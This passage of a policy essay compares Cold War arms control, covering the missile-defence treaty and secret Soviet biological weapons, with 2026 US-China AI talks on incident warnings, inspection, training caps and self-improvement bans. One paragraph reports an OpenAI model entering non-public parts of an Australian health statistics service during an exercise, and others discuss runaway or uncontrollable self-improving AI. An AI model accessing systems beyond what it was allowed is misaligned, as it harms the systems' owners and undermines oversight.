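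This account explains how the scientists changed their minds much better than it explains how the government did. Rani finds that Soviet scientists had good access to the leadership, but that there is very little direct evidence of what they told it. Soviet officials did start using the American argument, but they may have done so only because Washington would understand it. The leaders might also have decided that missile defence would not work, and so had little to lose by limiting it, whatever they thought about stability. Rani considers this explanation about as likely as Evangelista's view that the scientists' argument was crucial.

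Others think Moscow feared that the Americans would build a better defence. The Soviet General Staff believed it was behind in missile quality, multiple warheads and command systems, according to testimony cited by Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. That study is about biological weapons, so it shows that Soviet officers worried about American technology but not that this worry produced the treaty. The timing fits, since Kosygin refused before the Americans had decided to deploy a defence, and Moscow signed after President Nixon chose in 1969 to deploy Safeguard, a system to protect American missile fields. But the scientists also had the years in between to persuade people.

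The balance of offensive missiles had also changed. In 1967 the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States, so a freeze would have kept it behind. By 1972 it had more land-based ones.

Each country's later actions give some support to the fear explanation. A government convinced that defences were dangerous should have doubted the value of its own, but the Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow, which the treaty allowed. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted that a radar near Krasnoyarsk had broken the treaty. The United States shut its only site in 1976, though mainly because it was expensive and would have protected little.

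The scientists probably gave Soviet leaders an argument that was useful to them for other reasons. Adler may still be right that the idea mattered, because without it the negotiators might never have thought of banning a defence. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew because it wanted protection from countries with only a few missiles.

### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. His government said such weapons had little military use, although its own secret trials had shown that they could kill on a massive scale. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, suggests that he wanted to discourage poorer countries from acquiring a cheap alternative to the atomic bomb. These two explanations are compatible, because a country with thousands of nuclear warheads gains little from a second way of killing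 millions of people and loses a good deal if small countries get one.

Soviet officers were not very enthusiastic about biological weapons at the time either. Zilinskas cites a scientist from the programme who claimed it was so unproductive in the late 1960s that the military command considered closing it. Most of the defence ministry's highest officials thought nuclear weapons were far superior. So in 1969 the two armed forces may not have differed much in how they valued biological weapons.

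Soviet views changed because of genetic engineering. Scientists could use it, for example, to make plague bacteria resistant to common antibiotics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent biochemist with access to Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, argued that the new techniques could produce deadlier germs and that the Americans were likely to try. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, supported him.

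Several of Ovchinnikov's former colleagues said he had no personal interest in weapons and wanted influence and money for Soviet biology. In one story, which may be apocryphal, he said the Central Committee would not pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". If true, the story would help explain how the state came to believe in a weapon its own officers had neglected.

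*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) dates the approval of a massive expansion of the programme to the end of 1971. In the same year, Moscow dropped its objections to Britain's proposal for a separate treaty on biological weapons, and it signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspection system, and American and Soviet negotiators had removed a ban on research from the British draft. The Soviet programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, not counting a large test site. In preparation for a major war, it could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year.

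Doubt about American honesty may have encouraged the expansion. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists in the programme that the United States was still developing biological weapons. In August 1972, the leader of a Soviet delegation complained that its tour of a former American weapons laboratory was superficial. Zilinskas also suspects mirror-imaging, the assumption that another country works like one's own. In 1970 an American army journal published an article about weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups. A Soviet journal would almost never have printed such an article without official approval, so Soviet officers probably took it as a sign of American policy.

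The FBI and the US Army made the doubt worse by feeding the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological research from 1965. Even after Nixon's announcement, a double agent told the Soviets that a secret weapons programme continued. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the deception stopped by the middle of that year.

Historians of the programme have given different answers about how much the deception mattered. In their 2012 book, Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that it "may have led to" the massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work, as quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of the same book, says more cautiously that the deception may have reinforced an existing belief. In 2014, Leitenberg told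 Congress that, judging by his interviews with Soviet officials and scientists, the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention.

Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme had ended, but might not have told everyone else. If so, the doubt was probably more sincere among scientists and ordinary officers than among the people best placed to know. Sincere or not, it was useful to anyone who wanted money for the Soviet programme. Supporters of that programme had a reason to expand it even if they believed Nixon, because countries that did not know about the new germs could not prepare vaccines or treatments for them.

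The programme stayed secret until 1989, when the director of a Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow about it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, and Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, but Russia has since gone back to denying it. The convention remains in force, and Russia's military biological institutes were still closed to outsiders when Zilinskas wrote in 2016.

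### When a disagreement helps

Rival states can restrain themselves without agreeing on what a weapon is worth. Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for a treaty because he thought the United States would lose little. If Soviet leaders thought missile defence would not work, they also lost little by agreeing to limit it in 1972. But when a state gives up a weapon it considers to be of little use, a rival that values the weapon more may doubt that it has really done so. Soviet officers who expected engineered pathogens to be very effective weapons had trouble seeing why a richer country would abandon them.

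A disagreement can also make cheating attractive. Suppose a state gains v by secretly keeping a weapon that its rival has given up. It has a chance d of being caught, and getting caught would cost it P. Cheating pays if

v > d × P

In a made-up example, the penalty for being caught cheating (P) is 100. For biological weapons, the chance of being caught (d) is 0.2, because their laboratories look like ordinary ones, so the expected penalty is 20. A state that values the weapon (v) at 5 complies, while one that values it at 40 cheats. A nationwide missile defence needs huge radars that satellites can photograph, so d might be 0.9. The expected penalty is then 90, and even the state with a v of 40 complies.

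This may help explain why Soviet leaders who worried about American technology accepted limits on one weapon but secretly built biological weapons. Their worry gave them a reason to restrain the Americans in both cases, but they could hide only the biological weapons. The penalty for cheating also turned out to be low there, since Western governments mostly protested in private.

Treaties also reflect what their negotiators believe at the time, and the two easiest ways to write one, by limiting measurable features or by banning certain purposes, have opposite weaknesses. The 1922 naval treaty limited tonnage and gun size, which foreign navies could estimate fairly well, but it hardly covered ships whose importance few admirals foresaw. The Biological Weapons Convention instead bans germs and toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", that have no peaceful justification. That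 wording covered genetically engineered germs before anyone had made one. But outsiders can't determine purpose from photographs, and the same difficulty applies to AI data centres.

Three cases are too few to show how often such agreements work. Two of them involve the same governments in the same year, and many of the Soviet records that would show what leaders believed are still secret. The cases also differ in ways other than belief, including the cost of the weapons and how easily a rival could see them. An arms control researcher commenting on Rani's study warned against choosing a case because it succeeded, and said a single case is better for showing how something can happen than how often it does.

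All three cases here also ended in a signed treaty, so they leave out talks that failed. At the Geneva naval conference of 1927, Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer, larger ones that could cross the Pacific. The two countries were on good terms and could easily count each other's cruisers, but they did not reach an agreement.

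## Whether the United States and China can agree to hold back on AI

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they have not agreed to limit anything. They use different names for the technology in their published accounts, whereas the British and American negotiators who failed at Geneva knew what they were trying to limit.

### Three meetings in 2026

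President Trump visited Beijing in mid-May. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quoted a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson as saying that the two leaders had agreed to government talks on AI. Both sides also promised a relationship of "strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the official accounts and found that the two governments did not mean the same thing. Washington presented the meeting as a set of deals, while Beijing presented it as a doctrine.

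Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators attributed American interest in AI talks to Washington's fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. This explanation fits the adoption bet, since the commentators measured progress by how many countries would use Chinese AI.

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism in September, during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Biden administration had held separate AI talks with China in Geneva in 2024.

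Xi Jinping then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed AI seventh of the eight outcomes. The White House published the American version in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed the two AI passages together.

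| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to "SI" | Risks and benefits related to "AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Agreement to say "super intelligence" | Yes | Not mentioned |

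In October the two governments discussed making AI cooperation an outcome of their leaders' next meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, and agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported no new commitment on AI and no session of the AI dialogue. Two days before the meeting, the governments had not announced a date for a session.

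### Two names for one technology

If the names "superintelligence" and "AI" reflected different theories, the dialogue would face a problem from the start. Few if any of today's systems would count as superintelligence in the usual sense, so talks about it would concern future systems, which suits the frontier bet, while talks about AI could cover anything from a frontier model to a hospital's scanning software.

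But Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explains that he dislikes the word "artificial" because it makes intelligence sound "fake". The American wording therefore mostly reflects his taste in words, and is weak evidence of which AI capabilities the US government thinks will be decisive.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use the new term "super intelligence". Xi apparently did not use it himself. In Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi wanted to keep "AI" under human control, while Trump wanted more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". Chinese officials may have just let Trump use his term in American documents.

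The name could still cause trouble, because Trump has asked his science adviser for a legal definition. If the definition is narrow, American officials might decide that an accident involving an ordinary model doesn't need to be reported through the warning channel, while Chinese officials expect to hear about it.

The topics each government wants to discuss are better evidence of its beliefs. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him as wanting to keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology". China's public summary did not mention testing. In September Xi had spoken of guarding against "misuse or malicious use", a natural worry after Mythos. But both governments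 talk about human control, so their concerns have more in common than their slogans.

The United States and China disagree more plainly about who should make the rules. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, alongside its dialogue with the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that Trump vowed at APEC to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI. China hopes dozens of developing countries will adopt its models, so it has a reason to prefer a forum where those countries have votes.

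### Warning each other

The incident channel is the most concrete thing the two governments have agreed on, but they have left most of it undefined. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements do not specify who would staff it, which incidents count or what should happen after a warning. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

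A recent accident shows how this might happen. In June 2026, during what OpenAI described as an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Because the victim was Australia, it is unclear whether Washington would have owed Beijing a warning. If the service had been Chinese, Beijing would have seen an intrusion from an American company's computers and had to guess whether anyone had ordered it.

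A duty to report AI accidents would not cover discoveries like the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in widely used cryptography. Nothing had gone wrong with their models, but the findings mattered more to Chinese security than most accidents would. A duty to report dangerous capabilities would cover such findings, but American officials would be much less willing to accept it.

Either country can warn the other of a danger without giving up any capability. American officials may still think the United States gives up more, because American companies build the most advanced models and would probably have more to report. China gains more from early warnings because so many of its banks and offices depend on AI. Each government would be tempted to withhold a warning that would embarrass it or reveal a weakness its spies were using.

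The channel should survive a change in national beliefs about AI better than most limits would. If Beijing came to believe in the frontier bet, it would want American warnings even more. The greater danger is that one government won't answer the other. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need "a habit of talking" before an emergency.

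It also matters which officials are on the channel. Bessent, a finance minister, worked on it, and the first AI session took place within trade talks. The two militaries plan a separate memorandum on crisis communication. If a runaway model looked like a cyberattack, the officials who knew it was an accident might be on one channel and the officers deciding how to respond on the other.

### Why inspection is hard to accept

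An agreement to limit AI would take more than warnings, because each side would want to know that the other was complying. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why states seldom reach arms control agreements. Inspections must reveal enough about a state's weapons to prove that it is complying, but not so much that they help an enemy attack it. Often no amount of inspection can do both. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the Cold War superpowers. Together, these three cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries.

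A made-up example shows how beliefs affect whether the two countries can agree. A limit on AI is worth 15 to China, and China would lose 100 if it were caught cheating. Inspections that have a chance d of catching a cheat harm the host by 50 × d, because the inspectors learn company secrets and see where to aim sabotage. China would gain only 10 by cheating, so a d of 0.1 is enough to deter it. Those inspections harm China by 5, which leaves it with a net gain of 10 from the agreement.

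Now suppose American officials hold the frontier bet and assume that China does too. They think cheating would be worth 40 to China, so they insist on a d of 0.4. China would lose 20 from inspections that thorough, which is more than the limit is worth to it, so it refuses. The American officials then take the refusal as a sign that China has something to hide. Both sides would have kept the agreement, but it fails because one misjudged how much the other wanted to cheat.

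Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply this problem to civilian technology in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They consider how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors have to look closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and if the technology is also deeply integrated, a close look exposes many secrets unrelated to the agreement. A technology with both properties falls into a "dead zone" for arms control, because any inspection good enough to catch cheating reveals too much.

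AI fits that description well. The same model can answer a bank's customers and look for flaws in a rival's software, and an inspector would have to read the bank's data to tell which it was doing.

The problem is less severe for training than for use, because training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips for weeks or months. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check such training without handing over the model. Chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the numbers they were working on, and the company would keep a record of its training run. Inspectors would test whether the fingerprints from a sample of chips matched the record. They would need to know where all the important chips were, and neither government could be sure of that today, given how many chips Chinese companies smuggle or rent abroad.

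Vaynman and Volpe have also proposed a cartel of states and firms. A cartel works by controlling supply, so its members could keep dangerous capabilities from everyone else without opening their own military programmes to each other. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar during the Cold War, when both worked to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

The leading American companies might like a cartel, since scarcity would let them charge more, which is also a reason to be suspicious of the idea. China would have to give up more. Chinese companies attract foreign users by giving their models away, and China has presented itself to developing countries as the power that shares its technology. A cartel would require China to stop this sharing, which its strategy of winning users abroad depends on.

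### A cap on training

A cap would forbid training runs that use more than a fixed number of calculations. Washington would probably think it was giving up more than Beijing, because a cap set slightly above what today's best models required would let Chinese companies catch up while American ones waited.

China might not welcome a cap on the size of AI models. A missile freeze in 1967 would have kept the Soviet Union behind the United States, and Chinese officials could worry that a cap set below the best American models would do the same to China. They would probably also ask why the United States still needed chip controls if neither country could train a model above the cap.

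A fixed cap on the number of calculations used in training would not limit capabilities for long. If better methods made training three times as efficient every year, after three years a company could get 27 times as much out of the same number of calculations. To hold capabilities steady, the negotiators would have to cut the cap to a twenty-seventh of its original level, and both sides' companies would object. Companies could also get better results from a finished model by giving it more time to work on each problem, which a cap on training would not limit.

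If China became convinced of the frontier bet after signing an agreement, it could train through rented data centres abroad, and the United States would have trouble proving whose model was running there. An American company could more easily hide a large training run in its own data centres, but a US administration would have to trust thousands of employees to keep quiet.

If the United States and China agreed to cap AI and the agreement then collapsed, the race between them might be more dangerous than before. A cap would bring the two countries closer in capability, and in the race model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, close rivals who think a small lead is decisive take the greatest risks.

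### Limits on military uses

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither army was known to want AI controlling its nuclear weapons, so the two sides gave up very little by agreeing. That also makes the agreement durable, because neither leader would have much reason to withdraw if he changed his mind about AGI.

A limit on autonomous drones would be much harder to agree on, because both armed forces expect to rely on them. China might think it was giving up more, since it has the factories to build drones in huge numbers. American planners might think their own side was giving up more if they expected drones to stop an invasion fleet in the Taiwan Strait. If each side believes it is making the larger sacrifice, each will ask the other for something extra in return.

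Outsiders could not verify a promise to keep humans in control of armed drones by counting the drones. A drone that needs a soldier's approval to fire looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can remove that requirement overnight. An army would be tempted to remove it in wartime, when enemy jamming cuts the link between drone and operator. It would then have to either break its promise or lose the drone.

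A change in beliefs about AGI would not break the agreement, because generals would want drones whether or not they expected AGI to be decisive. A new theory of how to win a war would break it, for instance if a war elsewhere showed that fully autonomous swarms beat everything else.

### Banning AI that builds better AI

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Amodei's proposed speed limits have a similar purpose, though he opposes a pause.

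The bill has not become law. Its chances may have improved when Republicans lost ground in the midterm elections, but Trump has resisted new guardrails because he wants to preserve the American lead. A law would also bind only the United States. Chinese leaders could ignore it if they doubted that a lead of months mattered, but would see a chance to get ahead if they thought it did.

If the two countries agreed to a ban, those who believe in the feedback loop would give up the most, and they are mostly in the United States. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek would also lose something, since he reportedly expects to reach AGI through a self-improving "singularity". A Chinese planner who mainly wants AI in factories would lose little, at least until the factories needed better models.

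This would be the hardest of the four limits to enforce. It has the same unclear red line as MAIM, and an inspector would have to monitor the work inside the laboratory, where the most valuable secrets are.

The threat of punishment may not deter cheating either. A state that secretly set off rapid self-improvement might become too powerful to punish, so the gain from cheating would be very high and the expected penalty close to zero. A state that came to believe this after signing would have strong reason to cheat and to suspect its rival of cheating too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's point about sabotage is more hopeful when applied to cheating. Leaders who expect such a system to escape everyone's control would see no gain in cheating, so shared fear of the technology could keep the ban in place even if the threat of punishment could not.

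### A deal that both sides think they have won

States that value a technology differently have one advantage in negotiations, because each can offer something it values little. In the earlier example, State A believes the frontier weight, w, is 0.8, State B believes it is 0.2, and each thinks it leads by 36.

Now suppose B promises to give up 10 units of frontier work in exchange for 10 units of help from A with adoption. A estimates that its lead grows from 36 to 40, while B estimates that its own lead grows from 36 to 50, so both governments can present the deal as a victory.

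The deal was easy to sign because A and B disagreed about w, but they can't both be right. If w turns out to be 0.8, B has traded away something valuable and is further behind than before. If w is 0.2, A has strengthened a rival that was already ahead. Each side learns more about w as the technology develops, so one of them will probably want to leave the deal.

In practice, China might accept a limit on frontier training in exchange for American chips for running models in hospitals and factories. But Beijing's coolness towards Nvidia's H200 suggests that it may not want American chips in return. Many chips that run models can also train them, so supplying such chips could help China break the agreement. Market access or lower tariffs would be safer to offer, and the two governments are already bargaining over both.

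Regular reviews could help an agreement survive new evidence. The negotiators might meet after each generation of models, look at the results of agreed tests, and raise or lower the limits. The 1972 treaty on missile defence provided for a review every five years, and allowed either side to leave on six months' notice if its supreme interests were at stake. Five years between reviews would be far too long for AI, and six months' notice might be too long as well. If automated research ran ten times as fast as today's, as in the earlier example, six months would bring five years of progress at today's rate, and a state that had secretly prepared to leave could use all of it.

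Frequent reviews can also weaken a limit, because a company that expects it to lapse next spring will keep its research team together and its chips ready. The limit then delays a race without making it less intense. Washington and Beijing seem to prefer short arrangements. Their trade truce, for example, runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A short truce is tolerable for tariffs because a government can restore them in a day, but a country that loses its lead in AI cannot regain it that quickly.

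A better arrangement might tie the notice required for withdrawal to how fast a state could break out of the limits. If a cap also restricted how many chips each side could put in a single cluster, a state that left the treaty would need months to build a larger one, and its rival would see the construction. The limit would still protect the rival after the treaty ended.

### Countries outside the agreement

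A pact between the United States and China would not bind other countries. Chinese companies rent much of their computing power abroad, so the governments that host those data centres would have to help enforce a cap. They have little reason to help, since a host country that is counting on data centres as an industry would lose customers if it admitted inspectors and could gain some if it refused.

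Unlike the United States and China, Europe has few companies near the frontier (France's Mistral is the best known), so a cap on the largest models would restrict it little for now. It might even welcome a cap, because a government that expects to lose an open race gains by slowing the leaders. Japan accepted a smaller fleet in 1922 for the same reason. But Europe would have this reason only while it expected to stay behind. If a European laboratory approached the cap, or if European leaders came to believe that superintelligence would determine whether Europe stayed independent, those leaders would have the same doubts as China about a limit set by others.

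Both sides also need Europe, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips. If Europe stayed outside a cartel, the cartel's members could not fully control the supply of computing power. If Europe joined on American terms, Beijing would see the cartel as another version of the export controls.

European law could supply some of the definitions that the American and Chinese governments have left out. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, roughly what Meituan used for LongCat 2.0. Developers of such models must test them and report serious incidents, which the Act defines by their results, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. American companies that sell their models in Europe already have to work with these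 rules. Trump might reject the definitions because they are European, but his officials could adopt similar ones without citing the EU.

Russia would matter more for limits on military uses of AI. Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for a three-way summit, where nuclear arms were expected to be on the agenda. Russia has little stake in frontier models, so it could accept a cap on training without giving anything up. But it uses drones heavily in Ukraine and could refuse any limit on autonomous weapons. American and Chinese generals would then each have a reason to refuse one too.
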